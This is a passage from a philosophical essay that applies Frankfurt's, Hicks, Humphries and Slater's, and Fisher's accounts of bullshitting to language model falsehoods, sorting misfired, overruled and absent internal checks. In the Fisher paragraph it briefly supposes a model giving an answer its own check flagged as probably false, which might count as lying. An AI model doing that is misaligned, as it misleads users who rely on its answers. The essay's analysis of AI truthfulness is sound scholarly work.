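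Frankfurt's definition separates the cases most usefully if we set aside his assumption that the speaker has a mind. A misfire resembles an honest mistake, because the model would probably have abstained if the signal had been right. The same is true of a familiar falsehood in a chat model that abstains when its recall is weak. But Cheang's group studied such errors in base models that had not been trained to abstain, so many of those errors probably belong under "no check".

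Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition gives the same result in every row, because no check can give intentions to a model that has none. The other half of their argument, which infers a model's aims from its design, is now harder to defend. Their claim that developers design chatbots to be convincing and not accurate described part of the training. A developer that finds questions its model gets wrong and trains the model to decline them has also designed it to avoid saying false things.

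Fisher's definition of bullshitting depends on whether the model assessed its answer before giving it. A signal about a name is an assessment of the question, not the answer, so a misfire counts as bullshitting on a strict reading. Familiar falsehoods are harder to classify. Fisher excuses a person who repeats an error from a bad newspaper, and "Chicago" also comes from something the model picked up from its sources, but the model didn't evaluate it before giving it as the answer. If a check indicated that the answer was probably false but was overruled, the model did assess its answer, so by her definition it oddly wasn't bullshitting, though "lying" might be the better word if a model can lie.

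The difference between an overruled check and no check is a matter of degree, because a signal's influence can shrink gradually to nothing. A model whose signal of ignorance prevented one in a thousand false answers would not be indifferent to truth by Frankfurt's standard, but it would give users almost as many false answers as if it had no such signal.
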